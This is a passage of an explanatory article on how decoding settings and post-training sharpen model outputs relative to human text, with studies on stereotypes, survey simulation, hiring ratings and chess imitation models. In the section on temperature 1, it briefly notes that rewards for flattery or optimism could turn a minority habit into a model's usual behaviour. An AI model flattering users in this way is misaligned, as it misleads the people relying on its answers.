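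OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. Developers can switch it off, and so set a temperature, in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists the same rule for the earlier GPT-5.2.

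Neither Anthropic's release notes nor OpenAI's guide gives the settings that apply when users can't choose their own. Developers who tried to change the temperature of the earlier GPT-5 reported that it had to be 1. The newer models may well use 1 too, perhaps with some truncation, as Google does, but a company could also vary the temperature within an answer without telling anyone.

### Where greedy decoding persists

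Researchers still often use greedy decoding to test models, including models whose developers advise against low temperatures. Arthur, for example, tested seven reasoning models and one ordinary chat model, all with greedy decoding in the main comparison. The models chose the better of two explanations for an everyday event, and 120 people answered the same 160 questions.

In that experiment, DeepSeek-R1's mistakes fell on questions that people also found hard. People were right 82.5% of the time on the questions R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Each question had two options, so slightly more than half of people's answers to the second group matched R1's wrong answer. R1's greedy output contains only the wrong answer, so a study with one greedy answer per question can't show whether the model was also split between the two options. Because R1 is not a pure imitator,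 the results also don't show that greedy decoding turned a human split into a constant error.

Arthur also ran three of the models 10 or 25 times per question at the temperatures their developers recommend. The number of tokens a model wrote then correlated more strongly with the time people took. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. But averaging many runs removes random variation, so the temperature may have contributed little to the improvement.

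Commercial code can also keep an old setting in use. Sample code in Google's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, when the program needs output in a fixed data format. Developers who copy such samples get greedy decoding even if they never considered the setting. The financial software system that kept getting stuck in loops also used greedy decoding in 2025.

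Outside chatbots, choosing the most probable output often makes sense. A spam filter that gives a message a 51% chance of being spam normally labels it spam, rather than drawing the label at random. The survey *Beyond Tokens* found that beam search still suits translation. OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser, Whisper, starts at a temperature of 0 by default and tries higher ones only if the transcript looks too repetitive or too improbable. Users of all these systems usually want one answer that is as accurate as possible, and have little use for a sample of what different people might have said.

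Robot policies that output a single action can depart from human behaviour in another way. A policy trained to minimise the squared distance between its action and the human one does best by outputting the average of what people did. If half of the drivers in the training data pass a tree on the left and half pass it on the right, the average action steers into the tree, which no driver did. A policy that learned probabilities for the two manoeuvres would avoid this under both plain sampling and greedy decoding.

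### Why temperature 1 no longer means human frequencies

Plain sampling from a chatbot reproduces the probabilities the model has after post-training. Developers often post-train by rewarding answers that people rate highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original imitation model. If r(y) is the reward for an answer y, and β is the strength of a penalty measured in KL divergence, then the best possible policy under this objective is

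p_new(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The odds between two answers are thus multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between their rewards. Temperature never changes which answer is more probable, so no temperature below 1 can help the right answer in the bat-and-ball example. At a temperature of 1, a reward that multiplies the right answer's odds by 10 raises its probability from 40% to 87%. A reward for flattery or optimism would work the same way, and could turn a habit of a minority of writers into the model's usual behaviour.

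Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, measured how far the output of several models had narrowed compared with human text. They took 742 books from the review site Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had the models write up to ten reviews per book. A program then labelled each review positive or negative. The table below gives the share of books with an average above 0.95, where 1 means positive. With at most ten reviews per book, that requires every single review to be positive:

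| Reviews by | Training after the imitation stage | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 | None | 5.9% |
| Vicuna | Imitation of example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Example conversations and human ratings | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed mix, including human ratings | 100% |

The three models in the middle share the same 13-billion-parameter base, so they differ mainly because of post-training. The base model was close to people, as expected of a fairly well calibrated imitator. Wu and colleagues could not confirm that the models had trained on these reviews, and they used only reviews of 300 to 700 words, which may be more critical than short ones. Either problem could distort the comparison with people, but neither explains why the chat version is so much more positive than the base model.

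A rough calculation converts this effect into a temperature. If every book had the same rate of positive reviews, the figure for people would correspond to a rate of about 70%, and the figure for Llama 2 Chat to about 98%. If a review's tone were a single choice, a temperature of about 0.2 would turn 70% into 98%. The conversion is crude because real books differ in how much people like them, but it suggests that post-training can sharpen one feature of the text about as much as a very low temperature would.

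Users can't easily reverse this by raising the temperature. Llama 2 Chat reached its 82.1% at a temperature of 1.2, which already flattens the probabilities. On the same crude assumptions, getting from 98% back to 70% would take a temperature more than four times as high. The temperature also applies to every token, including those that determine spelling and grammar. At 1.5 without truncation, only about half of the model's reviews passed a basic test of coherence. Wu and colleagues also tried starting at a temperature of 10 and lowering it to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, but a large gap remained.

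Changing the prompt helped somewhat more. With prompts for reviews in the style of particular people, the share of books with only positive reviews fell to 58.1% for Llama 2 Chat but was still 97.6% for GPT-4.

Post-training may also have made the models' code less varied, with better results. For each of 100 easy programming problems, Wu and colleagues compared 20 correct human solutions with correct solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A plagiarism detector found heavy overlap among the models' solutions and none among the human ones. Across all attempts, the models were right more than twice as often as people, and their programs typically ran faster and used less memory. The open models couldn't solve these problems, so the study has no base model for comparison and can't separate the effect of post-training from that of greater programming ability.

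These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the narrowing was known earlier. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus called it mode collapse, after OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept answering the same question in nearly the same words. The 2026 experiment on words such as "only" suggests that the narrowing persists, but that experiment also had no base model for comparison, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain. It probably varies a lot by task, because it depends on what the developers rewarded.

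Most deployed systems therefore do sharpen the model's output distribution, but for different reasons. In translation and classification, much of the sharpening comes from decoding, and an error's frequency depends on whether it is the most probable output. In a chatbot at a temperature of 1, decoding adds at most some truncation, and an error's frequency depends more on whether post-training made it more or less likely.

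With open models, anyone can sample from the base model and the chat model at the same settings to investigate how much of any narrowing in the answers comes from training and how much from decoding. This is harder with commercial models. OpenAI withholds the token probabilities of its GPT-6 models as well as the temperature setting whenever the model reasons. Outsiders can still ask the same question many times and count the answers, but they can't separate the effect of training from that of decoding.

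## Measured effects on stereotypes and opinions

To measure what decoding does to human tendencies, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only how they choose its outputs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known and clear example of amplified stereotypes, although it doesn't quite meet that standard. The researchers trained a program to label photographs with the activity and the person doing it. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training photographs, but 84% of the cooks the program labelled in new photographs.

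The program also exaggerated the skew in other activities. Men were the agents in 87.8% of the training photographs of "tuning" and in all of the program's predictions. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40.2% in the photographs to 12.2% in the predictions. Across all 212 activities, the skew increased by about 5 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points for activities that were already heavily skewed.

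The program always chose the description with the highest score. It didn't label every cook a woman, presumably because many photographs show clearly who is cooking. Suppose half of them do, and the program gives "woman" a probability of 67% in the other half. Choosing the more probable label then makes every unclear cook a "woman", which brings the total to 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5%, very close to the measured figure. Drawing the unclear labels at random according to their probabilities would keep the total at 67%, but would get only 56% of the unclear cooks right instead of 67%.

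The "half" in this example is a guess that happens to fit. Zhao and colleagues didn't run their program with random draws, so part of the increase may come from training.

### Comparing a model's belief with its stories

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, a study of two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. These models start with a passage of blanks and fill them in any order, often several at a time, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers asked both models for 80-word stories about people in 60 occupations. They used three versions of the request, and each model wrote 20 stories per version. Another language model labelled the main character's gender, and its labels were right for 98.5% of a sample that people checked.

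A diffusion model computes probabilities for every blank at once, so a single computation gives the probabilities of "she" and "he" at each position before the model has written anything. Che and colleagues find the position near the beginning of the story where a gendered pronoun is most probable. They call the female share of the pronoun probability there the model's belief. For a manager, LLaDA's belief was 66% female.

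To check this measure, the models wrote 120 stories for each occupation by plain sampling, one token at a time. The belief closely predicted the share of women in these stories, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream. Any difference between the belief and the share of women in ordinary stories should therefore come from the decoding method.

With LLaDA's default method, only 21% of the managers were women. To summarise all the occupations, Che and colleagues fitted the line

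log-odds of a woman in the stories = α + β × log-odds of a woman in the belief

A faithful method has a slope β of 1 and an α of 0. For a single choice between two options, a temperature T gives a slope of 1/T, because it raises the odds to the power 1/T. LLaDA's default method had a slope of 1.80. If α is ignored, this slope turns a belief of 80% into 92% of the stories.

The slope can't explain the result for managers, though. A slope above 1 would enlarge a 66% majority of women, but LLaDA's stories turned it into a minority. Even with the fitted α of −0.79, which shifts the line towards men, it predicts about 60% women for a belief of 66%, so the managers are an extreme case.

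The belief is also not a frequency from human writing. It correlated strongly with the real share of women in each US occupation, but both models had gone through post-training, and Che and colleagues didn't measure how often people write about female managers. Their comparison shows how much decoding adds to a model's existing skew.

### Why keeping the most confident tokens favours the majority

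At each step, LLaDA's default method draws a token for every blank. It keeps the tokens with the highest model probability and erases the rest, which it redraws later. It therefore erases unusual tokens more often than common ones.

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% at some blank, and the method keeps a drawn "he" half of the time and a drawn "she" a quarter of the time. On each draw, the chance of writing "he" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the chance for "she" is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The blank therefore ends up as "he" 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% of the time, although every draw used the model's exact probabilities.

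Che and colleagues call this peeking because the method checks the drawn token before keeping or discarding it. They estimate that peeking multiplies the odds of the more probable gender by about 2.3 in LLaDA, which would lower a 40% chance of the less probable gender to 22%. They estimate a factor of about 50 for an optional peeking method in Dream.

The alternative is to choose the positions first and draw their tokens afterwards, so that a rare token is as likely to stay as a common one. Here are LLaDA's slopes with both methods when nothing is cut off:

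| Temperature | 1/T | Positions first | Tokens first (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.73 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.43 |

When the method chooses positions first, the slope falls roughly as 1/T but stays below that value throughout, partly because LLaDA was filling in two tokens per step. With one token per step at a temperature of 1, the slope was 1.01, almost exactly faithful. Raising the temperature helps much less with the default method, because the method keeps erasing the extra unusual tokens this produces.

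The main experiment used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9. At those settings, choosing positions first lowered the slope only from 1.80 to 1.53, so most of the amplification remained. Greedy decoding had the steepest slope, 2.17. Raising the temperature enough to bring the slope down to 1 made the text worse. At a temperature of 1 with positions chosen first, 87% of the English stories contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

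The shift towards men seems to have another cause, the order in which the model fills in the blanks. Both methods in the table start with the positions where the model is most confident. For occupations with a belief between 40% and 60%, this led LLaDA to write about 14 percentage points fewer women than an even split, whereas filling in the blanks in random order did not have this effect.

Che and colleagues traced this to the words around the pronoun. They stopped stories just before the first gendered word and had the model finish them in random order. The main character was male in 69% of the stories about evenly balanced occupations when the model had begun with its most confident positions, compared with 49% when it had begun in random order. The early words had apparently made a man more likely. The effect was stronger when the model filled in more tokens per step. With the default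 method, the share of men in these stories rose from 55% at one token per step to 80% at four.

This shift can turn a female majority into a male one, so it is a better explanation for the managers than peeking is. It isn't universal, however, since Dream's stories shifted towards men even in random order. (Che and colleagues propose a remedy, Fork-First Sampling, which settles the character's gender before the model writes anything else.)

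### Models that write from left to right

Most chatbots write from left to right rather than choosing which position to fill next, so only temperature, truncation and similar settings can have this kind of effect. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) provide the most relevant evidence about imitation, because their models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, had no post-training. They generated 100 continuations of each prompt, such as "The man worked as", and used a classifier to label whether each one portrayed the person negatively.

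As the temperature rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the share of GPT-2's continuations that were negative rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. Lowering the temperature therefore made negative text rarer for both groups, but it increased the ratio of the men's rate to the women's from about 1.2 to about 1.7. This is roughly what the odds formula predicts. Most continuations were not negative, so sharpening reduced the negative ones, and the proportional reduction was larger for women, whose rate was already lower.

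So a developer who lowers the temperature may get text that is less hostile but more unequal. Dhamala and colleagues also found that a decoding setting can change which group is portrayed more favorably. In GPT-2, the advantage switched between Christians and Muslims at a top-p of about 0.65.

Newer models show smaller or less regular effects. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 in GPT-OSS-20B. When nothing in the prompt suggested a gender, the model's pronouns followed cultural stereotypes more closely at the lower temperature. When the prompt contained relevant context, there was no systematic pattern. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested whether models associate particular places with men or women, and found that temperature made little difference to most of them. The exception was a DeepSeek chat model that gave "man" and "woman"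 nearly equal probabilities for some places. A low temperature widened those small gaps, as expected from the 51/49 example.

Some results appear to contradict the idea that sharpening amplifies stereotypes. In *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet. Beam search was the least biased method on three measures, followed by greedy decoding, then top-k and nucleus sampling. Two of these measures compare the sentiment of text about different groups, and the third compares the words that appear near male and female terms. On two other measures, which compare the proportions of positive, neutral and negative text between groups, beam search and greedy decoding differed little from sampling.

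Beam search produced the least varied text, and Sheng and colleagues warn that the three measures ignore how varied the text is. A model that wrote the same bland sentence about everybody would get a perfect score. That would reduce unequal treatment, but it wouldn't mean the model had kept the human frequencies.

Measures of toxicity can give the opposite result. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) reports that greedy decoding gave GPT-2 disproportionately high ratios of toxicity in text about women to toxicity in text about men. The study used only one greedy continuation per prompt, compared with 20 at other temperatures, so a few toxic sentences could strongly affect the ratio. For short continuations, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reversed which gender the more toxic text was about.

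A preference can also persist at a high temperature. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit between 0 and 9. It chose 7 every time at temperature 0, about 70% of the time at 0.7 and about 40% of the time at 1.5. They conclude that the preference comes from the model's probabilities and that random sampling doesn't remove it.

That is correct, since temperature never changes which option is most probable. But decoding still had a large effect in the same figures, where lowering the temperature raised GPT-4o's most common answer from 70% of responses to all of them. Vo and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a fair ten-sided die rather than with people, so the figures don't show how strong this preference was in human text.

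### Averages that hide all-or-nothing prompts

Che and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, for the same stories. Women were the main characters in 78.6% of them at a temperature of 1, 79.3% at 0.7 and 81.7% under greedy decoding, an apparently small difference.

An average can hide large changes that cancel out. If a model makes the character a woman 70% of the time for half of the prompts and a man 70% of the time for the other half, then half of all characters are women. Greedy decoding would always produce a woman for the first half of the prompts and a man for the second, so the average would stay at 50% even though each prompt's outcome had become constant.

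The same thing could be happening in Qwen, despite its small overall increase. For example, if 80% of the prompts had a 90% chance of giving a woman and the other 20% had a 33% chance, plain sampling would give 78.6% women overall, the measured figure. Greedy decoding would give 80% if it picked the more common gender for each prompt. Since greedy decoding returns the same story every time for a given prompt, the measured 81.7% means that about 147 of the 180 prompts always give a woman and the rest never do.

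Alternatively, most prompts may already have been close to all-or-nothing at a temperature of 1, in which case greedy decoding really did change little. Che and colleagues report only the overall averages for Qwen, which fit both explanations.

Their data on opinions do show prompts becoming all-or-nothing. They gave LLaDA and Dream 250 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, 20 times each. A question counted as collapsed if one answer made up at least 90% of the outputs even though the model's belief in it was at most 70%. Here is the share of collapsed questions, in per cent:

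| Method | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, positions first | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Temperature 1, tokens first | 13.6 | 16.0 |
| Temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, positions first | 29 | 35 |
| Temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, tokens first | 37 | 42 |

Most of the collapse comes from lower temperature and truncation, which left-to-right models also use. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and three others 10% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first answer to 94%. A top-p of 0.9 then removes the other three, so the model never gives them.

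*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found a milder version of this contrast between averages and individual answers. Models answered survey questions in place of real respondents at three temperatures. The average and spread of the answers hardly changed. The answers for individual respondents changed considerably more, but remained strongly correlated across temperatures.

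The same problem affects *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024), an audit of hiring advice. Lippens had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, rate 34,560 pairs of job vacancies and CVs from 1 to 100. For each vacancy, the CVs differed only in the candidate's name. Candidates with Dutch names averaged 67.6 and the others 65.9. Lippens varied the temperature between 0 and 1.5 and found no significant effect on this gap.

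In this experiment the prompt includes the candidate's ethnicity, so lowering the temperature sharpens only the choice between ratings. ChatGPT gave a 70 in 42% of cases and a 50 in another 25%. Suppose that, for one vacancy, it gives a Dutch-named candidate a 70 with a probability of 60% and another candidate a 70 with a probability of 55%, and otherwise gives each a 50. Their average ratings are 62 and 61, but under greedy decoding both get a 70 and the gap disappears. If the probabilities for another vacancy are 52% and 47%, the averages also differ by one point, but greedy decoding gives one candidate a 70 and the other a 50.

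If there are 19 vacancies of the first kind for every one of the second, the average gap is one point with either decoding method. But greedy decoding puts the whole gap on one vacancy in twenty, where the candidate loses 20 points and perhaps the interview. Lippens tested for a change in the average gap, and that test wouldn't detect this difference. The result is good evidence that temperature didn't create the average bias, but weak evidence about the effect on individual candidates.

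### Survey answers under greedy decoding

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents want to know how opinions vary as well as what the typical opinion is. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real participants in the World Values Survey and had them predict 10,000 of these people's answers, using greedy decoding. For each question in each of the twelve countries covered, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human ones. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do.

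The most accurate model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 that Ziaei had further trained on the survey. It got 57.9% of the answers right, while always giving the most common answer to each question would have got 52.6% right. However, its ratio was only 0.50, and 0.11 for Nigeria.

Ziaei repeated the test at higher temperatures to check whether greedy decoding caused the result. At a temperature of 1, only 3.7% of the answers changed, and the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For a smaller model with similar training, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, 7.1% of the answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

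If sampling changes only 3.7% of the answers, the model gives its preferred answer a probability of about 96% on average, but the real person gave that answer only 58% of the time. The model had lost most of the human disagreement before decoding began, so greedy decoding could remove very little more. Ziaei attributes this loss to training, since the base model behind Tulu 3 had a ratio of 1.22, and the first stage of post-training reduced it to 0.59.

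The base model's answers varied more than people's did, even under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but these prompts described thousands of different people. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found something similar when models chose travel destinations. Describing different travellers produced an average of 17.6 destinations at a temperature of 0 and 17.8 at 0.2. A larger increase in temperature, from 0.1 to 1, made the choices more varied in all six settings tested.

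When the prompt doesn't describe a respondent, models' answers can lose much of their variety at any temperature. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave models a six-question personality scale with five answer options per question. Without a description of a respondent, the models chose the midpoint 60% of the time and never chose the second or fourth option. Their answers had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. Adding a description based on a single other questionnaire raised the entropy to 2.01 bits, far more than any increase in temperature did.

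Lowering the temperature can still make a model's answers less accurate when the model has kept some of the disagreement among people. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) compared models' expected answers with people's average answers across countries, and the error grew as the temperature fell, however the prompts described the respondents. Sharpening can therefore distort the average opinion as well as the spread, as in the earlier example where many people guessed a round 100.

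## When sharpening removes human errors

Sharpening can also make an imitation model better than the people it learned from. If people make many different mistakes but choose the right answer more often than any single mistake, greedy decoding always gives the right answer. Chess is a good test of this because websites have recorded billions of games between people of every level, and researchers can check each move with chess programs that are far stronger than any person.

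Maia is a family of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million games between players of similar rating, a measure of playing strength. Maia 1100, for example, learned from players rated 1100 to 1199 on the website Lichess, where the average is about 1500. Maia uses greedy decoding, outputting the move to which it assigns the highest probability without looking ahead (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020).

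Each Maia plays above the level of the players it learned from. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by its developers Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who tend to average out their idiosyncratic mistakes. It adds that Maia still makes many human-like blunders.

### Scattered and shared errors

Greedy decoding from an accurate model picks the choice people make most often, so it makes a mistake exactly when that choice is a mistake. Its error rate therefore depends less on how often people make mistakes than on whether they make the same ones.

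Suppose 55% of players find the right move in some position, and the other 45% split evenly among nine different mistakes. Only 5% of players make each mistake, so greedy decoding always plays the right move, and the error rate falls from 45% to zero.

Now suppose there are ten equally common situations. In three of them, 60% of people make the same mistake and 40% get it right. In the other seven, 10% of people make a mistake and 90% get it right. People are wrong 25% of the time overall, since (3 × 60 + 7 × 10) / 10 = 25. Greedy decoding is wrong in three situations out of ten, or 30% of the time. Here are the error rates in both examples, in per cent, if there is only one possible mistake in each of the ten situations:

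| Method | Scattered errors | Ten situations, overall | Three with a shared error | Seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 45 | 25 | 60 | 10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 6.9 | 21.6 | 69.2 | 1.2 |
| Temperature 0.2 | under 0.01 | 26.5 | 88.4 | under 0.01 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |

A temperature of 0.5 lowers the overall error rate across the ten situations because it removes more rare mistakes than it adds common ones. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss that the common mistakes had become more frequent. Under greedy decoding, every copy of the model fails in the same three situations and never in the other seven.

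Greedy decoding lowers the overall error rate only if it removes more errors than it adds. Here it adds 12 percentage points in the three situations and removes 7 in the other seven, so the total rises by 5. The total would have fallen if people had made mistakes more than about 17% of the time in each of those seven.

Majority voting has the same effect. If 101 people vote independently between two moves, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that these figures approach 100% and 0% as the committee grows. Greedy decoding from a model that has learned the individual voters' odds gives the same 100% and 0%, because it always picks the more likely move.

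### Can an imitator beat the best player it copies?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ask when an imitation model can outperform every expert it learned from. In their setting, k experts all face the same mix of positions, and a randomly chosen expert supplies the move in each one. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of the experts' probabilities. Under plain sampling, its expected score R is therefore the average of their scores:

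R(model) = (1/k) × Σ R(expert i) ≤ R(best expert)

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so plain sampling never beats the best expert in this setting.

The result depends on all experts contributing equally to every kind of position. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's. Each is right 70% of the time on an even mix of questions. But if each writes only about their own field, the training text is 90% correct, and plain sampling from a good model is right 90% of the time. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Plain sampling preserves the text's error rate, which can be lower than that of any of its authors on the same questions.

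Low temperature can beat the best expert even when all the experts contribute equally. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time, but one otherwise makes mistake X and the other makes mistake Y. Their average gives the right move a 40% probability and each mistake 30%. Plain sampling from that average is right 40% of the time, like both players, but greedy decoding is always right. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts, although the winning move only needs more probability than any other, not more than half. They prove that a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if greedy decoding does.

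They also prove that low temperature works when each expert knows a different part of the subject and guesses at random elsewhere. Suppose one player in ten knows the best move in a position with 30 legal moves, and the other nine pick at random. The best move gets 13% of the choices and every other move gets 3%, so greedy decoding always picks the best move. But if three of the nine choose the same tempting but wrong move, that move gets 32%, and greedy decoding always picks it instead. The proof relies on people guessing at random when they don't know the answer, which they often don't do.

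### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by training a network called ChessFormer on Lichess games from 2023. They trained separate versions on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. To estimate each version's rating, they had it play 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program.

At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy, the versions trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. For the first version, that is about 500 points above its training limit. Even with a 400-point gap, the stronger player can expect to score about 91% of the points. As the theory predicts, the versions exceeded their training limits only at low temperatures.

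To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that the version trained on players up to 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each one:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's top move | Plays one of its top five |
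|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged only about two percentage points per move, but it was more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low temperature helps mainly by avoiding mistakes at a few key moments. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so removing that blunder can change the result. Even at the lowest temperature, a third of the moves were still outside Stockfish's top five (last column).

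Some of the gain in rating may come from removing the network's own errors rather than human mistakes. ChessFormer generates a game as text, one character at a time, without access to the board, and it loses if it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts. Lichess doesn't let people make illegal moves, so the network can't have copied them from human games. Low temperature removes the stray characters that make moves illegal as well as human blunders, and the ratings combine the two effects.

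The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to lower diversity in its training data. In positions that came up more than 100 times, moves were most varied among players rated up to 1000 and least varied among those rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, players rated 1500 more often make the same errors as each other, and a vote can't remove those errors.

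This explanation is plausible, but the variety of moves is only indirect evidence for it, because a position can have several good moves. The positions that recur so often are mostly openings and endgames. The other two versions also stopped at about 1500, so that may be the limit for a small network that isn't given the board position.

Abreu and colleagues tested the role of scattered errors more directly, with invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, then trained GPT-2 on text by all of them. Each false belief replaced a name in the fact with another of the same type, chosen independently for each expert. So for a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were wrong in many different ways. GPT-2 completed more than 80% of the facts correctly under greedy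 decoding, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy was close to that of the experts.

This is a large improvement, but the experiment makes every error independent by design. Abreu and colleagues warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't be relied on. Zhang and colleagues say that low temperature removes errors, but that their results give no evidence that it produces solutions no human expert could devise.

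### Sampled and greedy play against people

Allie, another chess model, has played people on Lichess with both plain sampling and greedy decoding. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million games between players of all levels, with both players' ratings as part of the input. Users can therefore ask it to imitate a player of a given rating. In a study with 2,412 human opponents, the sampled version imitated players of the opponent's rating, while the greedy version always imitated a player rated 2500, which is about grandmaster level. These are the ratings at which the two versions and Maia performed:

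| System | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Allie, plain sampling | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy decoding | 1799 | 2260 |
| Maia, closest available version | 1251 | 2138 |

The greedy version was also imitating much stronger players, so the 665-point rating gap against weak opponents does not measure the effect of greedy decoding alone. Against opponents rated about 2500, both versions were imitating players of nearly the same strength, and the gap was 124 rating points. With that gap, the greedy version would score about two thirds of the points in a match between the two.

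Against weak opponents, Allie's sampled version performed within 34 points of the players it imitated, while Maia, which plays its most probable move, performed about 150 points above them. This fits the claim that plain sampling keeps human errors at roughly their original rate. Allie and Maia differ in other ways, so decoding may not explain the whole difference.

At the top level, both versions of Allie were much weaker than the people they imitated. The greedy version still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that only predicts the next move can't fully reproduce the results of that calculation. Sharpening closed about a third of the gap to 2500. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues closed the rest by adding search, with more of it in positions where Allie predicted a person would think longer, and this version performed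 at 2528 against the same group. Some of the errors that remained after sharpening were therefore the network's own, so we can't use them to tell how many errors strong players share.

### How many chess mistakes do players share?

Maia's success at predicting blunders is better evidence about shared errors. CSSLab (2020), the research group that developed Maia, reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than 25% of the time. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time, since a typical position has more than 30 legal moves.

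Maia would play the move it predicts, so it would make at least one terrible blunder for every four that people make in the same positions. Greedy decoding therefore removes at most three quarters of those human blunders.

Sharpening probably removes fewer blunders than Maia fails to predict. Suppose people made 100 terrible blunders and Maia predicted 25 of them. If half of the players in such positions choose the blunder Maia predicts, Maia must have predicted a blunder in about 50 positions, including 25 where the player avoided it. Maia would then blunder half as often as people. If only a quarter of players choose the predicted blunder, Maia would blunder as often as people. CSSLab doesn't report this share, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

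CSSLab argues that human play is not a mixture of good moves and random blunders, because nobody could predict random blunders. Maia predicted 25% of terrible mistakes, which supports the argument for those mistakes but not for the ones it missed. Some of the missed mistakes may be common ones that Maia hadn't learned, and the rest are presumably spread across many different moves.

*Introducing Maia* gives an example of a shared mistake, a pawn move to b6 that is tempting but wrong in one position. The Maias predict that people stop playing it at a rating of about 1500. The move presumably becomes gradually rarer among real players as ratings rise, but the Maias for lower ratings always play it in that position, and those for higher ratings never do.

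Other research finds that mistakes cluster in particular positions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network to predict whether more than 10% of players blundered in a position, using positions that had occurred more than ten times in their data. It was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes better than the player's rating or remaining time did. Players rated 2700 made more mistakes in positions where 90% of the legal moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. In a few common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones.

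Clustering is necessary for shared errors but not sufficient, because players can make different mistakes in the same position. If 10% of players blunder in a position but most of the others agree on a good move, greedy decoding still picks the good move.

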